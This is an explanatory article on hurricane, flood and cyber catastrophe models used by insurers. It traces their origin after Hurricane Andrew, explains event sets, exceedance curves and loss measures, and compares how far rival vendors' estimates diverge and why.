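# Disagreement between rival catastrophe models as a measure of model uncertainty

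## What is a catastrophe model, and why do insurers consult more than one?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how often a hazard, such as hurricanes, earthquakes or floods, will cause insured losses of each size. Insurers use the results to set premiums and decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. Regulators and rating agencies use them to judge whether an insurer could still pay its claims after a very bad year. A handful of firms build and license the models, and insurers or their brokers often run the same list of buildings through two or three of them. The results differ, sometimes by a lot, and many people in the industry treat the difference as a rough measure of uncertainty about the loss. Whether they are right depends on what is inside the models and why the industry came to need them.

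### Before and after Andrew

When American insurers began covering windstorms in the 1930s, they marked each policy with a pin on a map to avoid writing too many on one stretch of coast. Because big disasters were rare and the pins took time, much of the industry had stopped doing this by the 1960s and 1970s, according to Churney and Ma (2012) of the modelling firm AIR Worldwide. Many companies estimated their possible losses from their own limited claims history. In 1992, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016), some insurers were not monitoring how much property they covered in each place and estimated catastrophe losses from premium income. Over the previous twenty years, the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast had risen by 75%.

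Hurricane Hugo, the one big recent storm, misled insurers further. It hit South Carolina in 1989 and cost them about $4 billion, and the industry inferred its worst case for Florida from that figure, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012). Insurance & Technology reports that people had come to think of $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost them.

Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, south of Miami, on August 24, 1992. Within hours AIR, then a five-year-old company, estimated from its simulation that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Most of the industry did not believe it. Insured losses eventually totaled $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that at least 11 insurers failed by official figures and at least 16 by the industry's own. State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, survived a $4 billion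 loss only because its parent company put in emergency capital, according to Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997).

AIR's founder, Karen Clark, had explained the problem with claims history six years before the storm, in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark, 1986). She wrote that records of rare disasters are sparse, and that the insured property changes between disasters as people move to the coast, building codes change and repairs become more expensive. One of her examples was the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, which caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates of the losses from an earthquake of the same size in the San Francisco of the 1980s exceeded $30 billion.

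Three months after Andrew, Clark (1992) made the same point about Florida in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*. She wrote that Andrew and Hugo had nearly identical maximum winds, but that Dade County alone held more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. The National Hurricane Center later raised Andrew from Category 4 to Category 5, so the winds were less alike than she thought, but the population figures still support her argument. Hugo's $4 billion loss depended largely on where the storm landed.

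### One storm, one address

Clark's solution was to simulate the storms themselves. She fitted probability distributions to the features of the 113 hurricanes that struck the United States coast between 1900 and 1985: how many came ashore each year, where they landed, how low the pressure fell at the centre, how far from the centre the strongest winds blew, and how fast and at what angle the storms moved. A computer then drew thousands of simulated hurricanes from those distributions. Because she fitted distributions instead of redrawing the recorded storms, the simulation could produce hurricanes worse than any on record, and hurricanes on stretches of coast that had gone 86 years without one.

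Current models still begin with a list of invented storms, called the event set. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Catastrophe Modeling Overview* (2019), a set of slides by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, works through an example with one storm and one building. The model uses the storm's track and strength to compute the wind at each insured address, and at this building the peak gust is 120 mph. A vulnerability function then converts hazard intensity into damage as a share of the building's value. For this building, 120 mph corresponds to 40% damage, or $400,000 of its $1,000,000 value. Under the policy terms, the owner bears the first $50,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $350,000.

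The model repeats this for every address the insurer covers, adds up the payments to get the company's loss from storm 111234, and moves on to the next storm. The result is a table of thousands of storms with the company's loss from each.

The 40% is an average. Two similar houses on one street can suffer very different damage in the same gust, so the models use a probability distribution around the average, with some chance of no damage and some chance of total loss.

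### Reading the simulated years

To estimate yearly risk from individual storms, a modeller can distribute the storms across many simulated years, with none in some years and several in others. The example below shows ten such years, with invented figures for an invented insurer.

| Simulated year | Loss from each hurricane ($ million) | Total for the year ($ million) | Rank | Chance of a year at least this bad |
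|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | | |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 40% |
| 3 | none | 0 | | |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | none | 0 | | |
| 7 | 30 and 15 | 45 | 3 | 30% |
| 8 | none | 0 | | |
| 9 | 150 | 150 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | none | 0 | | |

The last column follows the rule in Verisk's *Combining Loss Metrics*. Each year's rank, from worst to best, is divided by the number of years. Plotting these probabilities against the losses gives the exceedance probability curve, which shows the annual probability that losses exceed each amount. The probable maximum loss (PML) is a point on that curve, the loss that a year will exceed with a stated probability. This insurer's 1-in-10 PML is $150 million and its 1-in-5 PML is $60 million. The average annual loss (AAL) is the mean over all ten years, including quiet ones. Here it is $270 million divided by ten, or $27 million.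 If the insurer covers $9 billion of property, its AAL is $3 for every $1,000 of insured value, a figure known as the loss cost.

(Year 7 had two storms. An insurer that wants to know about its worst single storm, perhaps because its reinsurance pays storm by storm, would enter 30 for that year instead of 45. Modellers call the two versions the occurrence curve and the aggregate curve.)

Ten simulated years are far too few for a reliable estimate. Year 9 alone accounts for more than half of the AAL, which would have been $12 million if the computer had drawn a quiet year instead. Actual event sets cover 10,000, 50,000 or even 100,000 simulated years, according to Verisk's *What Is AAL*. In a run of 10,000, the 100th largest loss is the 1-in-100 PML and the 40th largest is the 1-in-250. A 1-in-100 loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, including the year after it last occurred,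 and the chance of at least one during a thirty-year mortgage is about 26%.

Some event sets, such as those from Moody's RMS, give each storm an annual rate, while Verisk's assign storms to simulated years. Insurers can calculate the same quantities from either kind. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) lists five hurricanes, from one that costs $15 million and has a 0.3% chance of happening in a year to one that costs $1 million and has a 4% chance. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the products gives an AAL of $278,000. The chance of a loss of $5 million or more is the probability that at least one of the three storms that large happens, which is 1 − (0.997 × 0.994 × 0.989), or about 2%.

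In that table, a middling storm, with a $3 million loss and a 3% chance, adds $90,000 to the AAL, twice as much as the $15 million storm does. The AAL depends more on fairly common storms and the PML more on rare ones, so two models can agree closely on an insurer's average loss and still differ widely on its worst years.

### Randomness and ignorance

Nobody can know next year's loss, because of two kinds of uncertainty that Verisk's head of research, Jayanta Guin, calls by their standard names, aleatory and epistemic, in *Understanding Uncertainty*. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of events, which remains even if the model is right. Someone who knew the exact long-run rate of Miami hurricanes, for example, still could not say whether one will strike next year. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model or its parameters. For example, scientists have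 had no clear consensus on whether warm water at the sea surface makes hurricanes come ashore more often, or by how much, so Verisk has offered two event sets for United States hurricanes, a standard one and one that takes the climate into account. More research should in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it cannot reduce aleatory uncertainty. Guin concedes that the border between them is blurry, since what looks like chance sometimes turns out to be a process that nobody had understood.

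An exceedance probability curve shows aleatory uncertainty, which is how much losses vary by chance from year to year, assuming the model is right. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the curve itself is accurate. A longer simulation doesn't reduce that doubt, because even a hundred thousand simulated years are drawn from distributions fitted to roughly a century of real storms.

A catastrophe model's output shows little of its uncertainty. John Major of Guy Carpenter, quoted in slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society, imagines a model that reports a 100-year loss of $1,117,243,572. He interprets this as about a billion dollars, though it could be 600 million or maybe two billion.

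### The vendors

Most of the older firms have had two or three names because of mergers and rebranding, and studies from different years use different ones. The most convenient list of the firms comes from Florida, where the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to review hurricane models. An insurer that uses a model to justify its home insurance rates there must use one that the commission has accepted. The table combines the commission's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards*, as of August 12, 2026, with the former names in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). All of these acceptances expire on November 1, 2027.

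| Organisation | Former names | Hurricane model accepted in Florida | First met Florida's standards of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | Applied Insurance Research; AIR Worldwide | Verisk Hurricane Model for the United States 3.0.0 | 1996 |
| Moody's | Risk Management Solutions (RMS); Moody's RMS | North Atlantic Hurricane Models 25.0 | 1997 |
| Cotality | EQECAT; CoreLogic | Florida Hurricane Model 2025 | 1997 |
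| Florida International University | none | Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model 8.3 | 2006 |
| Karen Clark & Company (KCC) | none | US Hurricane Reference Model 5.0 | 2017 |
| Impact Forecasting, part of the broker Aon | none | Florida Hurricane Model 3.0 | 2019 |

Karen Clark founded AIR in 1987 and now runs a company that competes with it. RMS started at Stanford University in 1988. CoreLogic acquired EQECAT and later renamed itself Cotality. University researchers built Florida's public model. The model from Applied Research Associates, an engineering firm, met every set of Florida's standards from 1999 to 2021 but is not on the current list. Several large reinsurers also have their own models, which outsiders rarely see.

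### Why ask twice

An insurer with one model has an estimate of its 1-in-250 loss but no good way to check it. The commission's reference record of hurricanes covers only 125 years, from 1900 to 2024. If the true chance of some very large loss is 1 in 250 a year, the probability of seeing none in 125 years is 0.996 to the power of 125, or about 61%. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the probability is about 78%. A record with no such loss is therefore plausible in both cases, and an insurer whose model halved the true risk would probably never learn this from history.

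The historical record is of limited help in testing a catastrophe model because past storms hit different buildings. Estimating what an old hurricane would cost today requires a vulnerability function, which is part of the model being tested. Andrew is one of the best-studied hurricanes, yet estimates of what the same storm on the same track would cost today differ widely. Insurance Journal reports roughly $100 billion from RMS and Verisk and $70 billion from KCC.

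The Florida commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, and adds that accuracy cannot necessarily mean an exact match with known facts. That seems reasonable for a regulator of models of rare events, but it leaves an insurer with several accepted models and no official answer to which is closest to the truth. A 2023 state law lets insurers average them, as Insurance Journal reported in 2025.

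Running a second vendor's model is the cheapest available way to test an estimate of a 1-in-250 loss. Waiting for the evidence would take centuries. Building a model in-house is slow and expensive, and according to Guy Carpenter's slides, many insurers do not even license one and rely on their broker instead. Once the list of buildings is in a file, running it through another vendor's model costs little by comparison, and vendors differ in how they interpret the historical record, which scientific data they use and where their damage curves come from.

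It is a limited test. According to the same slides, it cannot fix the shortness of the historical record or mistakes in the insurer's own data. If a clerk has entered a timber house as concrete, every model will underestimate its risk.

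## How far apart are the vendors' estimates?

Few people outside the industry have seen two vendors' estimates side by side. Comparisons are rare because the firms that build the models seldom publish their output, as Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) point out in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*.

For a long time, the public had little evidence of how far vendors' estimates differed beyond the vendors' own remarks. At the World Insurance Forum in Bermuda in 2006, Karen Clark, then head of AIR, said that vendors' results might differ by only 10 or 20% in some areas and "by a factor of five or more" in others, PropertyCasualty360 reported. She and Hemant Shah, the head of RMS, also disagreed there about Hurricane Katrina, which had cost roughly $60 billion the year before. Shah placed a loss that size at the rare end of the curve, while Clark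 gave it a chance of about 3% a year, or once in 30 years on average. Yet Clark was the one who thought the storm itself extreme, because its radius was 30 miles, against about 10 for Andrew. Shah thought a Category 4 hurricane in the Gulf was not very unusual.

Since then a few public bodies have released enough output to measure the gap.

### Four models on the Texas coast

The best public comparison comes from the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which sells wind and hail cover to owners on the Texas coast who cannot buy it elsewhere. On November 30, 2024, it insured 281,072 buildings and other structures, worth $136 billion. The broker Aon supplied results for those structures from four models, including its own Impact Forecasting model, and TWIA published them in the 2025 edition of its *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses*.

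All four runs cover hurricanes and severe thunderstorms, leave out storm surge (which TWIA does not insure), allow for the rise in building costs after a disaster, and give the year's total loss before reinsurance. Because the runs also use the same buildings, the differences between their results come mostly from the models. The table gives the results under long-term rates, which assume that hurricanes occur at their average historical frequency.

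| Loss | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | CoreLogic | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | $361m | $387m | $295m | $295m | 1.31 |
| 1-in-20 | $1.67bn | $1.81bn | $1.34bn | $1.37bn | 1.35 |
| 1-in-100 | $6.19bn | $7.18bn | $4.96bn | $5.54bn | 1.45 |
| 1-in-250 | $10.50bn | $11.49bn | $8.42bn | $8.89bn | 1.36 |
| 1-in-1,000 | $20.11bn | $20.00bn | $14.15bn | $14.52bn | 1.42 |

At the 1-in-100 level the highest and lowest estimates are $2.2 billion apart. That mattered a good deal to TWIA, because Texas law at the time required it to have enough funding for a 1-in-100 year. (Its board settled on a weighted average of three of the models, which came to $5.41 billion according to the Texas Department of Insurance, and left out Verisk's.)

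The gap looks larger as a difference in probability. Verisk's model puts the annual chance of a loss of $7.18 billion or more at 1 in 100. Interpolating between the points on Impact Forecasting's curve puts it at roughly 1 in 190. The two models differ by 45% on the size of the 1-in-100 loss, but by nearly a factor of two on how often a loss that large will happen.

Impact Forecasting's and CoreLogic's AALs differ by only about $23,000, which is surely a coincidence, yet CoreLogic's 1-in-100 loss is 12% higher.

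In the Texas figures, the gap between the models does not widen steadily as losses get rarer, even though there is less history to constrain them. The ratio rises to 1.45 at 1-in-100, falls at 1-in-250, reaches 1.46 at 1-in-500 (a level the table omits) and is 1.42 at 1-in-1,000. Some of this variation may be noise, because the 1-in-1,000 loss depends on only the ten worst years of a 10,000-year simulation.

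Data from two neighbouring years suggest that the pattern of variation in the ratios also changes from year to year. The 2025 edition also gives results for the buildings insured in November 2023, and the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives results for those insured in November 2025. The ratios of the highest estimate to the lowest, again under long-term rates, are as follows.

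| Loss | November 2023 | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| 1-in-20 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 1-in-100 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 1-in-250 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 1-in-1,000 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.57 |

Over three years, the ratio barely moved at 1-in-100 but rose from 1.34 to 1.57 at 1-in-1,000. The ratio for the AAL, which ought to be the easiest quantity to agree on, fell and then jumped. A reader of the 2023 list alone would have concluded that the models agree better about the 1-in-1,000 loss than about the 1-in-100 loss.

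The jump in the average annual loss (AAL) came mostly from new model versions. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the value of the insured property grew by 12%. Impact Forecasting kept the same model version, and its AAL rose by 9%, which roughly indicates the effect of growth alone. The other three vendors had released new versions. Verisk's AAL rose by 20%, RMS's by 4%, and Cotality's (formerly CoreLogic's) by less than half a percent. Cotality's 1-in-1,000 loss fell by 4%, even though there was more property to damage. Nothing that happened to the Texas coast in those twelve months explains such different changes. The spread between vendors at any one date therefore depends partly on how recently each one revised its model.

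In this comparison, the choice of hurricane rates within a model affects the loss less than the choice of model. Every vendor also offers near-term rates, which reflect the hurricane activity it expects over the next few years. Switching to them in the 2025 edition raises the 1-in-100 loss by 4% for RMS, 7% for Impact Forecasting and 9% for Verisk and CoreLogic. The ratio between the vendors' estimates rises only from 1.45 to 1.47.

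### Florida, by ZIP code and statewide

TWIA's portfolio has 281,072 structures, so differences between the models can cancel in the total. If one model estimates more damage in Galveston and another estimates more in Corpus Christi, their totals can still be close. This doesn't help an owner who wants to know the risk to one house.

Vendors who want their models accepted in Florida must submit loss costs for every ZIP code. Heitfield (2026), in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, collected these filings for the seven models that the state's commission had approved in 2019 and in 2021. He averaged each vendor's figures for timber-frame and masonry homes. For each ZIP code, he then computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the seven estimates divided by their mean.

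The coefficient of variation averaged 0.34 across ZIP codes in 2019 and 0.31 in 2021, when it ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. The mean loss cost in 2021 was about $4.25 per $1,000 of insured value, so a typical coefficient gives a standard deviation of about $1.30. The coefficient for TWIA's four AALs is 0.14 on the November 2024 list and 0.20 a year later. This is a rough comparison because the places and models differ, but TWIA's lower values are what one would expect if part of the disagreement averages out over a large portfolio.

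Heitfield's seven models broadly agree on which parts of Florida are riskier but differ on how much riskier. In a couple of them, losses fall steeply from south to north, while in others they change more gradually, and some show a much sharper difference between the coast and inland areas. The lowest of the seven estimates for a ZIP code in the riskiest quarter of the state is often about the same as the average estimate for one in the next quarter down. Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to the modellers' judgment, since they all start from much the same data.

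For the state as a whole, the older filings also give each vendor's own margin of error, and these margins are more surprising than the estimates. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Mao, 2014), by a State Farm actuary, compiles the 1-in-250 losses that three vendors filed under the commission's 2011 standards. All three estimates are for the same property, the homes and businesses that the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state reinsurer, covered in 2007.

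| Model | Mean 1-in-250 loss | Vendor's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RMS | $86bn | $65bn to $110bn |
| AIR (now Verisk) | $94bn | $90bn to $100bn |
| EQECAT (now Cotality) | $100bn | $54bn to $151bn |

The highest mean is only 17% above the lowest, a smaller gap than between the highest and lowest figures in any of the Texas tables. But EQECAT's interval is about ten times as wide as AIR's, which is so narrow that both rivals' means fall just outside it, RMS's below and EQECAT's above. An insurer who compared only the three means in 2011 might have felt reassured and missed how much the vendors disagreed about the uncertainty of their estimates.

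Weinkle and Pielke (2017), in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, found a still wider range across five Florida models. According to Dusseau and colleagues' summary, the 95% bands for a 1-in-100 hurricane ran from $33 billion to $192 billion, nearly a factor of six. This range is not comparable with TWIA's 1.45, because it includes each vendor's own stated uncertainty as well as the disagreement between vendors. The models have also gone through several versions since. In her dissertation, *The Prediction Racket* (2013), Weinkle argued that Florida's rate-setters turned to catastrophe models to reduce their uncertainty about future losses and ended up describing more and more risk.

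### Seven flood models and 47 years of claims

Floods are harder to model than wind in that a few inches of ground level can decide whether a house floods. But flood estimates are easier to check, because the National Flood Insurance Program, run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), covers more than 90% of the residential flood insurance market in the United States and publishes its claims. It also publishes the results of the three models it uses when buying reinsurance, which come from Verisk, KatRisk and RMS. Dusseau and colleagues at the Woodwell Climate Research Center compared those results with the claims, then added four more models for which they could find figures, from KCC, Aon, Florida International University and First Street.

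To make the claims comparable with the models, they scaled up each year's payouts from 1978 to 2024 for inflation and for the growth in coverage, ZIP code by ZIP code, as if each year's floods had struck the properties insured in 2022. They divided the yearly average by the coverage in force, which gave a historical loss cost of $1.74 per $1,000. The models' average was $1.80, less than 4% higher. Their paper presents this as good evidence that the three models represent real losses accurately.

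The match depends on whether the models' losses are capped and which years of claims are used. They estimated that the worst year in the claims was about a 1-in-152 event, so they capped the models' losses at the 1-in-150 level, reasoning that the record contains no evidence about anything rarer. Without the cap, the models' average is $2.63. The claims from 2000 to 2024 alone give $2.37, which is 36% more than the full record gives, because losses were fairly steady until Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The capped and uncapped averages can each be compared with either period, which gives four different results for the same models.

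| | Claims 1978–2024: $1.74 | Claims 2000–2024: $2.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Models capped at 1-in-150: $1.80 | Models 3% higher | Models 24% lower |
| Models uncapped: $2.63 | Models 51% higher | Models 11% higher |

The longer record is less affected by chance, because one or two very bad hurricane years make up a smaller share of it. But, as the paper acknowledges, the scaling cannot add claims in places where nobody held a policy when the flood came, so the historical figure is bound to be too low. This problem affects the shorter record less.

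Even the full 47-year record is too short to settle the question. Dusseau and colleagues give the standard deviation of a year's losses as about $5.4 billion in both Verisk's and KatRisk's models. They note that the historical average of $2.27 billion a year is well within one standard deviation of the models' averages, but that test is very easy to pass because the standard deviation is more than twice the historical average. A stricter test would use the uncertainty in the 47-year average, which would typically miss the true figure by about $0.8 billion if the years were independent and varied that much. The capped estimate of $2.2 billion and the uncapped estimate of $3.2 billion are both consistent with the historical average by this test. The claims would reveal an error of a factor of three, but they are little help in detecting an error of a third.

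Florida produced a disagreement large enough to see without any statistics. The table gives the statewide loss costs for five models.

| Model | Florida flood loss cost per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| KCC | $0.17 |
| Florida International University | $1.81 |
| Aon | $2.20 |
| Verisk | $2.26 |
| KatRisk | $2.75 |

Four of the models' estimates are within about 50% of one another, but KCC's is one-thirteenth of Verisk's. This comparison is looser than the Texas one because Verisk and KatRisk modeled the federal program's actual policies, while the other three vendors each used a list of properties they had built for their submission to the Florida commission. The paper argues that the comparison still holds, because all the lists draw on the federal policy data and because a loss cost adjusts for the amount insured. That adjustment does not account for one list having more houses on low ground than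 another, so some of the thirteenfold gap could come from the lists, though it is unlikely that much of it does.

The paper suggests two causes inside KCC's model. The first is that KCC's vulnerability functions for flooding assign less damage to a given depth of water than those of Aon and the university. With 15 feet of inland floodwater in a house, KCC's damage stops at 56.8% of the house's value, against 72% for the university and 73.7% for Aon. Those figures are only about 1.3 times KCC's, so unless the curves are much further apart in shallow water, this leaves most of the gap unexplained. The second cause seems able to explain more. KCC generates a storm surge's peak height statistically and then fills in the connected land below that height, as if filling a bathtub, without simulating the movement of the water. Dusseau and colleagues think this probably contributes, though they could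 not run the models to find out how much.

First Street's model is an outlier on the high side. In the federally designated 100-year floodplain, its loss cost for the lower 48 states is $11.69, against an average of $7.82 for Verisk and KatRisk. Its AAL for single-family homes across the country is $20.3 billion, while a separate study that used KatRisk's model reached $7.1 billion. It also estimates that 38% more properties flood in an average year than the claims record implies, even though the federal program's customers live in riskier places than most of the homes in First Street's data. First Street's estimates are higher than the other models' in only 17 of the 48 states, and the excess comes mostly from a few of them, including Delaware and South Carolina, where its loss costs exceed $40.

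The Aon and Florida International University models seem to agree fairly well at the state level, with estimates of $2.20 and $1.81, but they agree much less by ZIP code. The r-squared between their ZIP code figures, which is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line relationship with the other can explain, is 0.47. That is the highest of the three pairings for which Dusseau and colleagues had data. Between Aon and KCC it is 0.10, and in some ZIP codes one model has a loss cost close to zero and another has almost $100. Such errors may largely offset each other for an insurer with policies all over Florida, but two models with the same state total can support opposite decisions about whether to buy a particular house.

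The paper reviews earlier studies with similar results. In Los Angeles, First Street's model and a university model agreed on which properties were at risk only about one time in four.

### Cyberattacks and wildfires

Models of cyberattacks differ more than models of hurricanes, probably because they are newer and have far less history to draw on. The size of the gap also depends on who measured it. In 2019 several cyber modellers modelled the same 46 American companies for a conference in London. RMS, which took part and so had an interest in the result, reported that the highest estimate was 4.1 times the lowest at the 1-in-100 level and 6.7 times at the 1-in-10,000 level, after leaving out one model as a clear outlier. Some of the gap came from inconsistent inputs. For one of the companies, two modellers had entered annual revenues of $750 million and $75 billion.

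Four years later the broker Guy Carpenter ran a much larger comparison, with 1.8 million policies and three vendors: CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* reports that the results were closer together than in the broker's previous comparison. They still ranged from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for a 1-in-50 event worldwide and from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200 event (Carrier Management, 2023). The highest estimate was 4.4 times the lowest for the 1-in-50 event and 2.1 times the lowest for the 1-in-200 event, the reverse of the pattern in London. Together with the Texas tables, this result gives little support to a general rule that models diverge as losses get rarer.

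All three vendors then revised their models, and Guy Carpenter repeated the comparison in *Refocusing the Lens* (2024). Singh (2024) reported that a company's revenue and industry were still among the main sources of disagreement, that the type of cover mattered less, and that the vendors' views were not necessarily converging. The 2024 comparison appears to be the latest public one of cyber vendors. The loss curve that Guy Carpenter (2025) published used only Guidewire Cyence's model.

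Wildfire may be the next peril for which vendors' estimates can be compared. California changed its rules in December 2024 so that insurers could use wildfire models to set their overall rates, and the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* lists notices for models from Verisk, Moody's and KCC. Insurers can therefore choose among three vendors, but there does not yet seem to be a public table comparing the models' estimates for the same set of homes.

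## Why do models built on the same history disagree?

The four vendors behind the Texas figures modelled the same buildings and had largely the same record of past hurricanes. Ming Lee, then chief executive of AIR (now Verisk), told Insurance Journal in 2011 that every company starts with the same raw storm data. He said results differ partly because companies make different scientific judgements and partly because they check their models differently. Modellers have a lot of room for judgement because the record is too short and patchy to answer most of their questions.

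### Where modellers have to choose

Modelers first choose between long-term hurricane rates and near-term rates that allow for a warm Atlantic. Michael Kistler of RMS argued for near-term rates in *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update* (2011), writing that a long-term average gives too few storms in active periods and too many in quiet ones. Vendors who agree still have to estimate how many storms warm water will produce. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's slides, *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues* (2012), compare two vendors' methods. RMS forecast sea temperatures and estimated landfalls from the forecast. AIR sorted the years from 1900 to 2007 into 60 warm ones and 48 cool ones and worked from the historical storms. RMS's method raised the estimated number of hurricanes reaching the United States by 21%, and AIR's raised it by 10%. The gap was wider for major hurricanes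 (Category 3 and above).

| Coast | Increase in major hurricanes, RMS | Increase in major hurricanes, AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 33% | 10% |
| Southeast | 58% | 29% |
| Northeast | 25% | 1% |
| Eastern Florida | 61% | 13% |

These are 2012 figures, and both vendors have revised their models since.

The second choice is how fast the wind dies down over land. A hurricane that leaves the sea loses its supply of warm, moist air, and the pressure at its centre rises, which meteorologists call filling. In 2011, according to Kistler, detailed measurements of filling went back only about 20 years. RMS made up for this with a weather model that simulated more than 1,000 years of landfalls, about 40 times as many storms as the historical record contains. AIR allowed for storms that regain strength over land. It estimated that these were less than 5% of landfalling hurricanes but thought they could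 add a good deal to inland losses.

Vulnerability functions are easiest to fit where there have been claims. By 2011 RMS held $18 billion of claims data, which had come mostly from Florida until Hurricane Ike hit Texas in 2008. For places without claims, it relied on building codes, surveys of storm damage, engineering simulations and consultants' opinions of local construction, and weighted these sources differently by region. When the Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission asked RMS why Alabama's buildings were in a less vulnerable group than Mississippi's and Louisiana's, the company's staff suggested building codes and climate but "could not be specific", according to the minutes, *Full Commission Meeting* (2011).

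Repairs also cost more after a big disaster, when builders and materials are scarce. The industry calls this demand surge. Its size depends on the economy in the year the storm strikes, so modelers can't estimate it from a list of past storms. In 2011 RMS lowered its allowance for demand surge to reflect the economy at the time.

The last choice modellers make is what to assume when an insurer lacks details about the properties it insures. In 2005 AIR found that most companies lacked the construction type or the use of the building for more than a third of their policies (PropertyCasualty360, *Insurers Reinsurance Data Flaw Exposed*, 2005). Claims Journal (2005) reported that many policies covering several sites gave only one address, typically the headquarters. RMS's 2011 model gave an unknown roof a damage curve that represented the mix of roofs in its county.

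The assumption can matter more than the choice of vendor. In sample accounts from slides by RMS (2009), improving the building data raised the AAL by 82% for one account and lowered it by 45% for another. RMS also warns that some insurers might "game" the model by entering real values for a building's good features and "unknown" for its bad ones.

### Two miles an hour

After Hurricane Irene in August 2011, AIR estimated insured losses in the United States at $3 billion to $6 billion. EQECAT (now Cotality) estimated $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, so the two ranges did not overlap. Clark told PropertyCasualty360 that the modellers had the same data, but very little of it. She said that overestimating the wind by a couple of miles an hour can change the loss estimate by 50 to 100%.

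Two miles an hour is a small part of any hurricane's wind, but it can change an insurer's loss by a much larger percentage. This is partly because the vulnerability function is steep, and more because of the deductible. In an invented example, a house is worth $300,000 and the owner bears the first $6,000 of damage. If a gust of 80 mph does 2.5% damage, or $7,500, the insurer pays $1,500. If a gust of 82 mph does 2.8% damage, or $8,400, the insurer pays $2,400. The wind is 2.5% faster, but the damage is 12% greater and the insurer's loss 60% greater.

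For a house with 40% damage, the deductible hardly matters, and a 12% rise in damage would raise the insurer's payment by only about 13%. Clark's figure therefore seems most plausible for weak storms and for places well inland, where typical damage is close to the deductible. Damage also varies among houses in the same gust, which reduces the effect. Even so, a modest disagreement about inland wind can double an inland insurer's estimated loss.

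### RMS version 11

At the end of February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its hurricane model, the first update to every part of the model at once since 2003. Hurricane Ike had exposed some weaknesses. According to RMS's slides for the Louisiana commission, the old model treated the winds Ike brought inland as a once-in-500-years event. Roofs had also failed at lower wind speeds than building codes implied.

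Version 11 made hurricanes weaken more slowly inland. It lowered wind speeds near some coasts, because new research had found less friction between strong winds and the sea. RMS refitted the vulnerability functions, increased the number of vulnerability regions from six to 14 and built a new storm surge model. It did not change the long-term number of landfalls. According to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Releases Latest U.S. Hurricane Models* (2011), RMS said it had checked the results against losses from more than 20 hurricanes since 1985.

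According to Canadian Underwriter (2011), RMS said that losses typically rose by 20% to 100% in the portfolios it had analysed. Changes in individual portfolios ranged from a fall of about 50% to a rise of nearly 350%. The state totals that RMS gave Louisiana, which use long-term hurricane rates, show how uneven the changes were.

| State | Change in AAL, residential | Change in AAL, commercial |
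|---|---|---|
| Texas | +76% | +89% |
| Georgia | +67% | +85% |
| Louisiana | +42% | +66% |
| Mississippi | −3% | −14% |
| Florida | −11% | +2% |
| Alabama | −34% | −27% |

Even the direction of the change in Florida depends on the calculation. The residential and commercial figures together fall by about 6%. But when Florida's commission approved the model in June, RMS said the state's expected losses had risen by 6.5%, according to Insurance Journal. The two calculations probably used different property lists or different earlier versions.

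According to slides from Liberty Mutual Reinsurance, the industry-wide 1-in-100 loss rose by 51%, with storm surge and RMS's near-term hurricane rates included. The company also reported that the old 1-in-100 loss had become 150% more probable, which makes it about a 1-in-40 loss.

Estimated losses rose most for inland insurers. "Basically, this makes Ohio a coastal state," said Frank Pierson of the reinsurance broker Holborn. In Florida, estimated losses rose by 50% to 70% for most companies and more than doubled for some that had avoided the coast. At least six insurers told agents that they were taking no new business, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011).

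RMS's rivals took advantage of the confusion. Lee asked what the fuss was about and said that a dramatic change between versions should be a red flag. EQECAT said that its own update would bring small to moderate decreases and would not change how storms weaken inland. Clark told PropertyCasualty360 that the jump in some mid-Atlantic estimates, which she put at 150%, was "silly", and that fixing one part of a model can break another. All three had a commercial interest in making these comments. AIR's 2010 update had also raised the Texas figures for one of Pierson's clients by 74%.

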